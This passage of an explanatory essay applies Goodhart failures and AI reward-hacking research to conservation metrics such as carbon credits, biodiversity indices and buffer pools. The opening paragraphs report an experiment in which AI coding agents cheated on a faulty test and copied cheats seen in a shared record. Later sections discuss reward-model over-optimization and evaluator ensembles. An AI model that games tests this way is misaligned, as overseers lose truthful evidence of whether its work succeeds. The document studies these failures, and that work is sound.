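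Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw one in the record went on to cheat. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

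One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that no model could fully pass without cheating. The results show that a model's safe record in solo tests is weak evidence that it will be safe in a team of agents, but they don't measure how often such cheating starts in ordinary use.

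### What carries over to ecosystems

An AI system would find it hard to discover new ways of gaming a metric by trial and error on real land. A coding agent learns within seconds whether a trick worked and can try again, whereas a forest manager waits years for results and can't replant the same valley thousands of times to see which version scores best. Simulators remove these obstacles, but tricks that exploit a simulator's mistakes may not work on real land.

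However, much of conservation's scoring is done by calculation. A computer can recalculate a baseline for a different reference area in moments, without waiting for trees to grow. The findings on reward hacking therefore probably apply best to crediting rules and least to direct manipulation of wildlife. Published project documents are roughly similar to Vaid's shared record, since a developer's software could read them to find which generous baselines certifiers had approved. Nobody has tested whether AI agents would copy those baselines.

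Slow feedback also delays the discovery of harm. In the earlier example, where wildlife benefits peak at a carbon density of 200, suppose a manager starts at 40 and adds 150 between wildlife surveys. The survey after the first addition shows a benefit of 99.75, close to the peak, and the survey after the second shows 51. A manager who adds only 30 between surveys would detect the decline when the benefit was about one unit below its peak. A faster optimizer needs more frequent surveys, or it will go far past the peak before anyone notices.

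Gao and colleagues could return to an earlier version of their model whenever the gold score fell. A forest manager can thin an overcrowded plantation, but can't bring back a beetle species that lived only there. If the damage is reversible, the best policy might be to keep optimizing until the outcome starts to get worse and then back off, but that policy fails the first time the damage is an extinction.

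### Search against measurement

Better AI could reduce regressional failures as well as increase them. In the earlier example, where errors had a standard deviation of 4, searching 1,000 sites instead of 10 doubled the overstatement. If automated surveys cut that standard deviation to about 2.3, the overstatement would fall back to what it was with 10 sites, and the chosen site would deliver 14.3 instead of the 11.4 from the 10-site search.

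The planners who chose river reserves from modelled fish maps would clearly benefit, because cheap sound recorders and image recognition could direct surveyors to the few species and places where the maps are worst. I therefore expect regressional failure to shrink under a well-run AI programme, provided the remaining errors have light tails and are mostly independent. Canopy maps that consistently underestimate tall forest don't meet the independence condition.

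### Reach beyond the data

Extremal failures look worse under a stronger optimizer. Planners needed decades of conventional forestry to produce the Italian spruce plantations. A system that could select faster-growing trees, control planting and tend every stand could produce forests even less like any in the Amazon surveys. Measuring ordinary forests more accurately might reveal little about these new ones.

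Better models of how ecosystems work could help, but only if the manager chose the right objective. In Carpenter and colleagues' simulated rangeland, a more precise controller could bring collapse closer by smoothing year-to-year fluctuations more completely, or make it less likely by damping slow fluctuations.

Powerful systems also change the world their training data came from, which Maier and colleagues call performativity. In a harmless case at OpenAI, a reward model slightly favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. MIRI recounts that models learned to mention such creatures and that the models' answers were then used to train new models, until several had the habit. An AI managing an ecosystem could likewise come to treat its own mistakes as normal if it retrained on data from forests it had planted. For that reason, and because some losses are permanent, extremal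 failure seems the most serious of the four for a system acting directly on land, though no experiment has compared them.

### Precision without the side benefits

Imprecise conservation often benefits more than its intended targets. Brummitt and colleagues relied on this when they defended their plant index. A system that could propagate, replant and guard each sampled species individually would weaken their argument, because it could raise the index while the surrounding habitat deteriorated.

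The nest boxes on the Hume Highway failed partly because nobody knew what superb parrots needed. An AI system with a better causal model might have predicted that the parrots would ignore the boxes. If it were rewarded for the number of parrots that bred, it would use that knowledge to protect old trees or design something better. If it were rewarded for the number of cavities, it would have no use for the knowledge and would look for a cheaper box. Better causal understanding therefore reduces mistakes when the goal is right, but it also helps a system pursue the wrong goal more efficiently. This follows from the definition of causal failure, but the size of the effect in the field is unknown.

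### Developers and regulators with the same software

For programmes that sell credits, adversarial failure is likely to grow first, because developers can already use general-purpose AI to read rules and run models. In the earlier example, a developer who tried four approved methods could claim 2.5 times the true benefit. With 1,000 permitted combinations of method, reference area and settings, and errors of the same size, the developer could claim almost 6 times the true benefit, without needing expertise or breaking any rule. The gain would be smaller in practice, because real combinations share maps and assumptions and so have overlapping errors.

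Regulators could run the same 1,000 combinations and see whether a submitted baseline was suspiciously near the top. Or they could ignore the submitted baseline and use the median, which would remove the advantage of searching. Software could also check every project's boundaries, maps and arithmetic for less than a consultant now charges to check one. This should make plain fraud harder, but it would not correct an error common to all the permitted methods, such as a failure to foresee Brazil's slowdown in deforestation. Two sides using similar AI models might also overlook the same things, and a certifier who earns more from more credits would still have little reason to look closely.

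Auditing is least useful against selective enrolment. An official with a capable AI assistant could soon work out in an afternoon whether a jurisdictional baseline is likely to be too generous, and apply for credits only if it is. Every statement in the application might be true, so a regulator could check them all and still issue credits for forest that nobody was going to clear.

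## Whether several metrics are safer than one

Using several metrics is a popular remedy for Goodhart failures. For example, a carbon programme that also required more birds and cleaner streams would be harder to satisfy with a generous baseline alone. How well this works depends on how the programme combines the metrics.

A weighted index multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Minimum standards set a level that each score must reach, however high the others are. A trade-off set leaves out only the plans that some other plan beats on every metric, and people choose among the rest. Suppose an agency is comparing four plans for a valley, each scored from 0 to 100.

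| Plan | Carbon | Wetland birds | Water quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plantation | 95 | 10 | 84 | 63 |
| Mixed woodland | 65 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| Wet meadow | 35 | 85 | 54 | 58 |
| Sparse woodland | 60 | 50 | 55 | 55 |

An index with equal weights ranks the plantation highest, even though it would lose nearly all the wetland birds. One extra point of carbon makes up for one lost point of birds, so the average doesn't show the loss. A minimum of 40 on every metric rules out the plantation and the wet meadow, and the mixed woodland is the better of the two remaining plans. A trade-off set rules out only the sparse woodland, so officials have to decide openly how many birds the extra carbon is worth.

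Adjusting the weights in a combined index can't always make it favor a balanced plan. Suppose one plan scores 100 for carbon and 0 for birds, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 45 on both. Whatever the weights, one of the first two plans will have a weighted average of at least 50, so the third never ranks first. Requiring at least 40 on both metrics would rule out the first two and leave the third.

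Trade-off sets become unwieldy as the number of metrics grows. Among 1,000 plans with unrelated scores, an average of about seven would remain in the set with two metrics, and about 157 with five. Officials would probably want software to shorten that list, which would require weights or minimums. The people involved may also want incompatible things. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, suggests structured discussion and compromise in such cases, and warns that a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than no metric.

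Minimum standards also have drawbacks. If measurement error makes a good site fail each of five independent tests 10% of the time, only 59% of good sites will pass all five. A minimum can also become a target. An earlier version of the same work, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), gives the example of a legal limit on airline crews' working hours, which airlines came to treat as the number of hours to schedule. A landowner whose birds score 60 might likewise let the score fall to the minimum of 40.

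### When more metrics reduce error

Suppose n metrics all estimate the same goal. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two metrics have a correlation of r. The variance of the summed errors consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance for the average:

error variance = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding metrics shrinks only the second term in the brackets. With σ = 4, going from one metric to five reduces the error variance from 16 to 3.2 if r = 0, but only to 10.9 if r = 0.6. At r = 0.6, even an unlimited number of metrics would leave it at 9.6.

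The table applies this to the agency that searched 1,000 sites, where true gains had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.

| What the agency averages | Score of the best-looking site | What that site delivers | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metric | 24.5 | 12.9 | 11.6 |
| Five metrics, r = 0.6 | 22.5 | 13.4 | 9.1 |
| 100 metrics, r = 0.6 | 22.0 | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Five metrics, r = 0 | 18.7 | 14.8 | 3.9 |

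Metrics that come from the same satellite layer are likely to have correlated errors. An analyst can use one map of canopy height to estimate carbon, habitat for canopy birds, and how well patches of forest connect. If the map underestimates the height of tall forest by 12 metres, as a global map did at one Brazilian site, all three estimates will probably be wrong there. An out-of-date image would also affect all three. Data from sound recorders and field botanists also contain errors, but mostly different ones.

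It is tempting to treat agreement between metrics as a sign that they are right. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the scorers share. They were studying AI "judges", models that grade other models' answers, but the algebra applies to any set of metrics that meets its assumptions. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their own average, is

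σ²(1 − r)(n − 1)/n

In the five-metric example, disagreement among the metrics is 12.8 when their errors are independent and 5.1 when r = 0.6. The average of the metrics with independent errors is much more accurate, so an official who preferred the set with less disagreement would pick the worse one.

Finding the shared error requires an outside reference, such as field measurements of biomass. But the reference has its own errors, and subtracting it from every metric makes those errors indistinguishable from an error the metrics share. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with unrelated errors solve this problem, because the analyst can calculate each metric's error against both and keep only what the two sets of errors have in common. They confirmed this in simulated data, where they could make the references independent. Two biomass estimates calibrated on the same field plots would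 not work, because their errors would be related.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independently nine AI models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, 100 people had answered each question. In the main test, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula n / [1 + (n − 1)r], where n is the number of judges and r is that correlation, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. The best single judge did about as well as the panel in this test and better in two others. By the same formula, five metrics whose errors had an average correlation of 0.6 would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

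Shared errors matter more under optimization because it favors answers that every metric overrates. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combined reward models in groups of five. Reward models that had scored almost equally well on ordinary test data disagreed much more once the researchers optimized against one of them. Groups resisted over-optimization better than single models, especially when each member had separate initial training, but they did not prevent it. Summaries became too long when the researchers rewarded quality and too short when they rewarded factual accuracy, because every model in the group had the same bias.

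*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) reported more optimistic results. In its reinforcement-learning tests, cautious use of a group of reward models always reduced over-optimization, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it without reducing performance. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this work used artificial preference labels, whereas they used labels from people. Conservation metrics also rely on imperfect human surveys, so Eisenstein and colleagues' less optimistic result is probably the better guide.

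Elaborate weighting may add little. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose the best of 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by about 3 percentage points and reduced the overstatement. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores clearly chose better answers than a plain average. But the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test had limited power to distinguish between the methods.

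### What happens to anything left out

Perfectly accurate metrics can still fail if they omit something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed an agent whose objective covers only some of the things its user cares about. Their model assumes that:

- The user always prefers more of each attribute.
- Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.
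- The agent keeps going until its objective is as high as it can get, or rises without limit.

They prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Under two further conditions, the user's utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes. The first condition is, loosely, that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

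Their example of a system that recommends online content adapts easily to a forest. Suppose people value carbon, timber, pollinators and soil life equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The programme measures only carbon and timber.

| Carbon and timber (each) | Pollinators and soil life (each) | Measured total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
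| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The measured total rises throughout, while the true total peaks and then drops below where it started. Adding metrics reduces the loss in this example. The true total would end at 10 with one metric, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. The loss is limited because no quantity in the example can fall below zero. Wildlife populations can't either, but a society that regards an extinction as an almost unlimited loss would be close to the theorem's extreme case.

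The assumption about resources is too pessimistic for many ecosystems. Animals that disperse seeds help a forest store carbon, so a capable carbon maximizer would have a reason to keep them even if its objective didn't include animals, though it would have no such reason to keep a rare orchid. Reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020) also raised concerns about whether its results apply to current real-world settings and how transparent its conditions are, according to the summary of their comments.

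Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The agent could hold every omitted attribute constant, but then somebody has to monitor the attributes that were too difficult to include. Or people could revise the objective regularly so that it always covers what matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people review the objective. If the agent might be wasteful, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch it off immediately.

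Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that metrics may need maximums as well as minimums. They trained a small language model to write dialogue using two scores, one for similar wording to a reference reply and one for similar intent. Raising either score improved the dialogue up to a point and then made it worse. The best combination of scores differed from the points at which each score, raised alone, began to make the dialogue worse. They therefore tried training methods that aimed for that combination instead of the highest possible scores, changing the weight on each score during training according to whether it had reached its level.

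AI training also commonly sets minimums without caps. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies training with one main objective and a required level for each of the others. Moskovitz and colleagues could find the turning points only because they had a separate measure of quality, an average of other automatic metrics. A forest manager would likewise need wildlife data to know where to cap carbon.

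### Safeguards for Dutch dairy farms

Bull, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Towards positive net outcomes for biodiversity*, built a composite index for the Dutch dairy industry and then added minimum standards because the index alone could mislead. They used data from 8,950 farms on seven indicators, such as ammonia emissions and the area of herb-rich grassland. They converted each indicator into an estimate of the fraction of the world's species that could disappear if the pressure continued, and added up the results.

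Land conversion dominated the total, mostly to grow ingredients for imported feed. Nitrogen and ammonia contributed little, although they are important causes of biodiversity loss within the Netherlands and a major political issue there. A planner who used only the index could therefore concentrate on feed and neglect Dutch nature. Bull and colleagues proposed these safeguards, which apply to the industry as a whole:

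| Indicator | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Permanent grassland | More than 62% of the land |
| Protein in feed from the farm's own land or region | More than 65% |
| Surplus nitrogen in soil | Less than 105,000 tonnes |
| Ammonia emissions | Less than 44,000 tonnes |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 35% below 2020 |
| Herb-rich grassland | 15–20% |
| Natural landscape features | 7–10% of the land |

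They also proposed limits on soy and palm products, and rules requiring any offsets to be made near the damage, in similar habitat and without long delays.

Meeting the safeguards would reduce the industry's impact by about 94%, according to the index. This projection partly depends on the assumption that certified soy and palm products cause no deforestation. Palm products accounted for about 60% of the land-conversion impact of bought concentrates, so certifying them removes much of the calculated footprint whether or not the plantations cause deforestation. Some of the co-authors also work for the dairy industry.

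The level of each standard matters as much as having one. The nitrogen limit of 105,000 tonnes comes from a rule that protects human health. A limit based on ecological standards would be three to twelve times stricter, at 8,700 to 35,000 tonnes. The grassland figure is based on the needs of one group, meadow birds such as the black-tailed godwit, and only about 8% of dairy land could be godwit habitat.

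Standards also make conflicts with production more obvious. Bull and colleagues estimated that bringing the worse half of farms up to the current median on the index would cut the impact by 48% and milk production by about 26%. The milk figure is rough because it comes from correlations between farms.

### Carbon projects that advertise wildlife benefits

Many carbon projects also promise biodiversity benefits and charge more for them. Zhou and Almond (2025), in *Biodiversity Co-Benefits in Carbon Markets?*, tested that promise by comparing land inside projects with similar land elsewhere, before and after each project began. Their main measure was the Human Influence Index, which combines land use, infrastructure, accessibility and population density. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate-governance institute, they report that human pressure rose by 3.7% on average.

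*Biodiversity co-benefits in carbon markets?*, the journal's summary, reports that two other biodiversity indices also worsened after projects began, and that projects often converted shrubland and light forest to pasture. Three indices that agree are better evidence than one, but weaker than three independent studies if they share satellite data, as they may well do. None of them counts animals or plants. For example, a new track used by forest patrols could raise the Human Influence Index while poaching fell. The results are a good reason to doubt the advertised benefits, but they don't show that wildlife declined.

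Nowak, Kling and Mitchard (2026), in *Biodiversity Co-Benefits in Carbon Markets*, criticize earlier financial research for using distant proxies. They plan to use more detailed biodiversity maps to compare forest projects that carry the "Climate, Community & Biodiversity" label with projects that don't. The comparison would usefully test a minimum standard in practice, because a project may earn the label for good plans without improving the forest. Their June 2026 conference abstract describes the method but gives no results.

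### Testing an index in a simulated sea

An index can also mislead because of which species it includes. *Making Robust Policy Decisions Using Global Biodiversity Indicators* (Nicholson, Collen and colleagues, 2012) used ten ecosystem models to simulate a ban on bottom trawling, or fishing with nets dragged along the seabed, and calculated how the Living Planet Index would change over 30 years.

| Region | Change in index | Change in total mass of vertebrates | Seabirds' share of species in the index |
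|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | −1.3% | +2.0% | 36% |
| North Pacific | −0.7% | +1.4% | 27% |
| North and Baltic Seas | −3.3% | +5.1% | 46% |
| Mediterranean and Black Sea | −0.8% | +3.4% | 57% |
| South Pacific | +5.3% | +7.5% | 34% |
| South Atlantic | −3.8% | +0.3% | 42% |
| Caribbean and Gulf of Mexico | −1.3% | +1.5% | 35% |

In the Mediterranean model, hake increased by 69% and rays by 112%. But the regional index included no rays, and 16 of its 28 species were seabirds, which could no longer feed on the unwanted fish that trawlers throw overboard. The recovering predatory fish also ate more prey. A government that judged the ban by the index might have reversed it.

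Total mass is a crude proxy too, and someone who cares mainly about seabirds might see the fall in the index as a fair warning. But nobody chose to give seabirds that much weight, and they dominated the index only because scientists had more data on them.

The same study tested the Red List Index on 53 species of large African mammals. The index correctly ranked better management of existing parks above expanding them, whereas a count of protected land would have favoured expansion. But when parks expanded without better management, or nothing changed, the index eventually began to rise although the species were no safer. Red List assessments cover declines over a limited period, 10 to 20 years for most of these mammals, so the index no longer reflected the worst early losses.

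Nicholson and colleagues recommend testing indicators in models before relying on them. A tougher test would let an optimizer choose the policy that raises the index most, then check what happens to the simulated species. CAPTAIN's developers did this when they rewarded the program for maximizing protected area. Such a test can expose a badly designed index, but it can't reveal a mistake that the simulator shares with the index.

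### Which of the four failures several metrics prevent

Averaging several metrics is a good remedy for regressional failure as long as their errors are mostly independent. Minimum standards don't average the metrics, and a programme that uses them to screen thousands of sites will still pass some that scored well on every metric by luck. This is much more likely when the metrics are derived from the same map.

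A minimum can limit extremal failure if it applies to something close to the goal. In the earlier forest example, where the true wildlife benefit is c − c²/400, a manager who pushed carbon density to 350 got a benefit of only 43.75. If the programme required a surveyed benefit of at least 90, the manager would have to stop at a density of about 263. But if analysts calculated the wildlife score from carbon, using the straight line fitted to young forest, the score at a density of 350 would be about 316. That is well above 90, so the minimum would have no effect.

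Adding metrics is less effective against causal failures. A programme that counted tree hollows, dead logs and flowering shrubs could end up with nest boxes, delivered logs and planted shrubs in a wood that was still young. Each extra metric makes an old wood harder to imitate, which helps, but a capable AI system may be able to satisfy them all with little effort.

An index can do the most harm in adversarial failure, because people can manipulate the weights as well as the metrics. Suppose a project scores 90 for carbon, 50 for water and 30 for birds, and the rules let the developer choose any weights between 0.2 and 0.6 that add up to 1. The developer can then set the index anywhere from 46 to 70 without changing the project. Fixed weights prevent this, but developers will still buy whichever points are cheapest, and industries will lobby over the weights before they are set.

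Minimum standards leave less room for such trading, although a developer can still cheat on each one. If a false score has a 30% chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has only a 2.7% chance of passing all three. If all three checks use the same map, that chance could still be 30%. Manheim similarly notes that testing more school subjects does not stop pupils from cheating. He adds that each new metric has to be examined separately for ways to game it, and that a complicated index can be harder to game but can also make gaming harder for its designers to spot.

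None of the three designs solves selective enrolment by itself. A remote, intact forest could meet high standards for carbon, birds and water while the project there changes nothing, so the programme needs a counterfactual for every metric it rewards.

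## Objectives that account for uncertainty or pay only on measured results

A counterfactual is an estimate, and so are most of the metrics a programme compares with it. A programme can account for this uncertainty in its rule for choosing sites or issuing credits. It can also delay payment until someone has measured what happened on the project's land and on similar land without a project.

### Correcting the scores before choosing

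Shrinkage replaces each score with the best estimate of the true value behind it:

corrected score = mean + k(score − mean)

This is the regressional model's formula, with a lower k for sites with noisier scores. Suppose true gains have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and an agency can fund one of two sites.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 24 | 18 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 6 | 1 |
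| k | 4 / (4 + 36) = 0.1 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 |
| Corrected score | 11.4 | 16.4 |

Site A has the higher raw score, but that score is probably mostly noise, so site B should deliver 5 units more. If both scores had an error of 6, A should still deliver more.

The choice between A and B depends on the prior, which is what the agency believed about gains before it saw the scores. If true gains had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 2, the estimate for A would shrink only to 20.3 and the estimate for B to 17.9, so A would be the better choice. An agency can estimate the spread from remeasured past projects. A landowner who wants site A funded has a reason to argue that exceptional sites are common.

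A more cautious rule is to rank sites by a lower confidence bound:

lower bound = score − z × error

A larger z means more caution. With z = 1.645 and errors that follow a bell curve, the true value of a site picked in advance will be above the bound 95% of the time. The bounds are 14.1 for A and 16.4 for B, so B ranks higher again. A would rank higher for any z below 1.2.

The lower bound does not correct for choosing the highest-scoring of many sites. When an agency's scores had an error of 4, the best-looking of 10 sites scored 16.9 and delivered 11.4, slightly more than its lower bound of 10.3. The best-looking of 1,000 sites scored 24.5 and delivered 12.9, far less than its lower bound of 17.9. The 95% applies to a site picked in advance, not to one picked for its high score. Shrinkage gives the right figure in both cases if the prior is right, so a careful agency would shrink the scores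 first and subtract any safety margin afterwards.

Whether an optimizer needs a margin depends on its task. An agency choosing where to spend its money should usually use the corrected score without a margin, because overestimates and underestimates balance out over many projects. A margin makes more sense for credits that permit emissions elsewhere, if society considers a false credit worse than a missing one.

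### Plans that can survive bad estimates

Sometimes nobody can say how likely an error is. Info-gap decision theory is a method for such cases, which Regan and colleagues applied to conservation management in 2005 and Moilanen and colleagues applied to reserve selection in 2006. The planner sets a minimum acceptable result and works out how wrong the estimates could be before the plan missed it:

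robustness = the largest h for which the plan still meets the minimum when every estimate is off by up to h × its error

If an agency requires a gain of at least 14, site A will still meet that minimum if its score is too high by up to 1.7 times its error, and site B if its score is too high by up to 4 times its error, so B is more robust. If the minimum is 17, these limits fall to 1.2 for A and 1 for B, so A is more robust. An agency that demands a very good result may therefore have to gamble on A, the site with the noisier score.

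A planner can account for uncertainty when choosing reserves by lowering each species' predicted chance of occurring at a site by h times the error in that prediction. The planner then looks for the network of sites that still holds enough of every species at the largest h. This makes the planner less likely to choose sites that look valuable only because of uncertain predictions, which was the weakness of reserves chosen from modelled fish maps. But the method starts from the predicted chances, so it gives little protection if they are far too high.

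### Picking at random from the good options

Quantilization, a proposal by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, limits how hard the optimizer pushes. The optimizer starts with a distribution P of ordinary options and picks at random from the top fraction q of them, instead of taking the best. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the cut-off as the lowest score M for which

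probability under P that an option scores above M ≤ q

This makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P. If 1% of the options are disastrous and q is 10%, the optimizer will pick a disaster at most 10% of the time, however high the disasters score.

The table shows the average true gain when this is applied to the earlier search of 1,000 sites, in which 1% of baselines were grossly inflated. For comparison, a site chosen at random would deliver 10.

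| How the agency picks | Ordinary errors only | With 1% gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| At random from the top 1% | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| At random from the top 10% | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| At random from the top 50% | 11.4 | 11.4 |

Sampling from the top 10% loses 2.7 units if all the errors are ordinary and gains 2.9 if some are gross. The best q depends on how common gross errors are, which the agency may not know. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies AI agents whose reward signal can be wrong, leaves open how an agent could adjust its threshold as it learns.

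Quantilization also reduces extremal failure. If P contains only the kinds of forest that foresters already grow, sampling from its top tenth will not produce a plantation denser than any they have seen. Quantilization is weaker against adversaries, because they can change P. If developers submitted enough inflated proposals to make up 10% of the pool, those proposals could fill the entire top 10%.

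### Deductions and buffer pools

Carbon programmes mostly use simpler safeguards. Some deduct a percentage of each project's credits, while others put that percentage into a shared reserve called a buffer pool. If fire or logging releases carbon that a programme has already credited, the programme cancels credits from this reserve. *Permanence Risks to Biodiversity and Nature-Based Carbon Offsets* (Dhond, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of several programmes.

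| Programme | How long the carbon must stay stored | Share of credits deducted or held back |
|---|---|---|
| California's forest offsets | 100 years | 8–20%, in a pool |
| Australia's carbon credits | 25 or 100 years, as the project chooses | 5–20%, deducted |
| Plan Vivo, an international standard | Usually 10–100 years | 20%, in a pool |
| UK Peatland Code | At least 30 years | 15%, in a pool |

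These percentages are meant to cover carbon released later, and they are far too small to cover inflated baselines. A 20% deduction would have lowered the 44 REDD+ projects' over-crediting ratio only from 10.7 to 8.6. Removing the excess would have required a 91% deduction.

zu Ermgassen, Swinfield and colleagues, in *Five rules for scientifically-credible nature markets*, suggest making buffers match the additionality that evaluators find. If only 20% of the credited benefit is additional, the programme should hold back four credits for every one it sells. In general it should hold back (1 − a)/a, where a is the additional share, which comes to nearly ten for the REDD+ projects. This would make the total about right, but it penalizes honest sellers as much as the rest. Like a lower price, it could drive out projects with real costs and leave the owners who change nothing. The average additionality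 would then fall, and the programme would need an even larger buffer.

The pools may be too small even for their intended purpose. Dhond and colleagues report that wildfire has already taken nearly a fifth of the credits in California's pool, far more than projects had contributed to cover 100 years of fire losses. A single hurricane or tree disease outbreak could use up the credits set aside for those risks.

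Pooling works best when losses are independent. If 100 equal projects each put 20% of their credits into a pool, the pool can cover the loss of 20 projects. If each project has a 10% chance of burning down and the fires are independent, the average loss is 10 projects with a standard deviation of 3, so the pool will almost certainly be enough. If drought gives the fires a correlation of 0.3, the average is still 10 but the standard deviation is 16.6, and a loss of more than 20 projects would not be surprising.

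Crediting can also increase the risk that the pool has to cover. Dhond and colleagues describe Californian projects whose incentive to maximize carbon discouraged thinning and controlled burning, which made severe fires more likely. Here, raising the metric now puts the long-term goal at risk, and a flat buffer contribution gives the owner little reason to stop.

Studies published between 2020 and 2025 mentioned fire more often than any other risk. But of all 137 studies in the review, 77% discussed institutional or social risks, such as poor monitoring and broken promises, while 34% discussed physical ones. These figures measure how often researchers discuss a risk, not how much carbon or wildlife has been lost to it.

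Another response is to change what counts as permanent, which would make the accounts look better by weakening the goal. Tonne-year accounting multiplies the carbon stored by the time it stays stored, so ten tonnes kept for ten years equal one tonne kept for 100, even though all ten tonnes could be back in the air after a decade. Long-term warming depends on cumulative emissions, so Dhond and colleagues warn that treating temporary storage as permanent can misstate progress.

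### When the better forecast gives the worse decision

Most of these safeguards need a model to estimate how large the errors are. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) showed that relying on the model that forecasts best can lead to bad decisions. Boettiger simulated a coastal ecosystem in which striped bass and cormorants eat three species of herring. A manager who could count only the bass and cormorants had to set a fixed fishing effort for bass and herring. Half of the manager's score came from conserving cormorants and half from the two catches.

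The manager could use either of two simplified models. Model A accurately predicted bass and cormorant numbers well into the future, but the policy that looked best under it earned only 38% of the highest possible score, and the animals steadily declined. Model B's forecasts were much less accurate, but its policy did almost as well as the best possible one. Boettiger tested both models on observations not used to fit them, so overfitting does not explain the result.

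A simpler invented fishery shows how this can happen. Here s is the stock left after fishing, in thousands of tonnes. The true growth each year is 0.8s(1 − s/100), and the manager catches that growth. The water can support a stock of 100, and the steady catch is largest when half of that is left. One model has the right capacity but uses a growth rate of 0.5 instead of 0.8. The other uses a growth rate of 1.12 and a capacity of 60.

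| | Stock left in the water | Catch the model predicts | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong growth rate | 50 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Wrong growth rate and capacity | 30 | 16.8 | 16.8 |

The second model predicts growth perfectly at the stock level it recommends, so the manager has no reason to doubt it. At a stock of 50, it would predict growth of 9.3 when the real figure is 20, but the manager never lets the stock recover that far. Forecast accuracy is itself a proxy for the quality of the decision here.

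In a second fishery simulated by Boettiger, learning from new data made the manager's decisions worse. The manager started with two candidate models and 99% confidence in the one that led to good decisions. After comparing forecasts with observations once, the manager had switched almost entirely to the other model. Learning reduced the value of the fishery by 58% compared with using the good model alone. With 42 candidate models instead of two, the loss was 32%.

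Boettiger notes that these simulations can't show how often the trap occurs in practice. They do show that narrow error bars and a good forecasting record are not enough to justify a policy. He recommends considering a broader set of models. A manager could also test a policy in simulated ecosystems that follow different rules, or let one stock recover to see whether the model is right about conditions absent from its data.

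### Crediting against what actually happened

Forecasts of deforestation are often poor. *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* calculated the baselines that approved methods allowed for four REDD+ projects. On average, the highest baseline for a project was more than 14 times the lowest.

Averaging over a whole country removes much of that choice but still leaves a large error. *Optimal durations of reference and crediting periods for estimating emission reductions* (Gamarra, Yanai and Neeff, 2026) compares past and later clearing in 71 tropical countries and territories between 1990 and 2025. With a five-year reference period, as one leading standard requires, later clearing differed from the baseline by 69% on average. The best overall combination, a 12-year reference period followed by a seven-year crediting period, still left a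 gap of 51%. Some of the gap may reflect real conservation, which the data could not separate from baseline error. Choosing the best periods for each country reduced the gap to 11%, but this relied on hindsight, and letting governments choose the periods would give them another setting to exploit.

Swinfield and colleagues therefore want certifiers to issue credits only ex post. The process has four steps:

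1. Analysts with no stake in the credits record the project's forest cover, past clearing, slope, elevation and accessibility.
2. They find unprotected land with similar values. One method pairs small plots inside the project with their closest matches outside. Another, called synthetic control, weights several outside areas so that their combined history follows the project's.
3. At the end of the crediting period, they measure how much forest both have lost.
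4. They credit the difference, converted to carbon, minus leakage.

The result is a dynamic baseline, which changes with the rate of clearing on the control land. In the earlier example of two states, the state that sold credits for doing nothing would earn none if clearing declined by as much on its control land. The state that held back rising deforestation would get credit for the 150,000 hectares it saved.

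This weakens the incentive to enrol selectively. An official who enrols just before an expected slowdown gains nothing, because the slowdown lowers the baseline too, and nobody can enrol to exploit a random error that hasn't happened yet. But an owner who has privately decided to keep a forest standing can still enrol it, and the control land will include forests whose owners decided otherwise. *Causal Carbon* (Ayers, Sanford and colleagues) shows that strategic enrolment can distort a market even when the only flaws are seemingly innocuous errors in measured carbon stocks.

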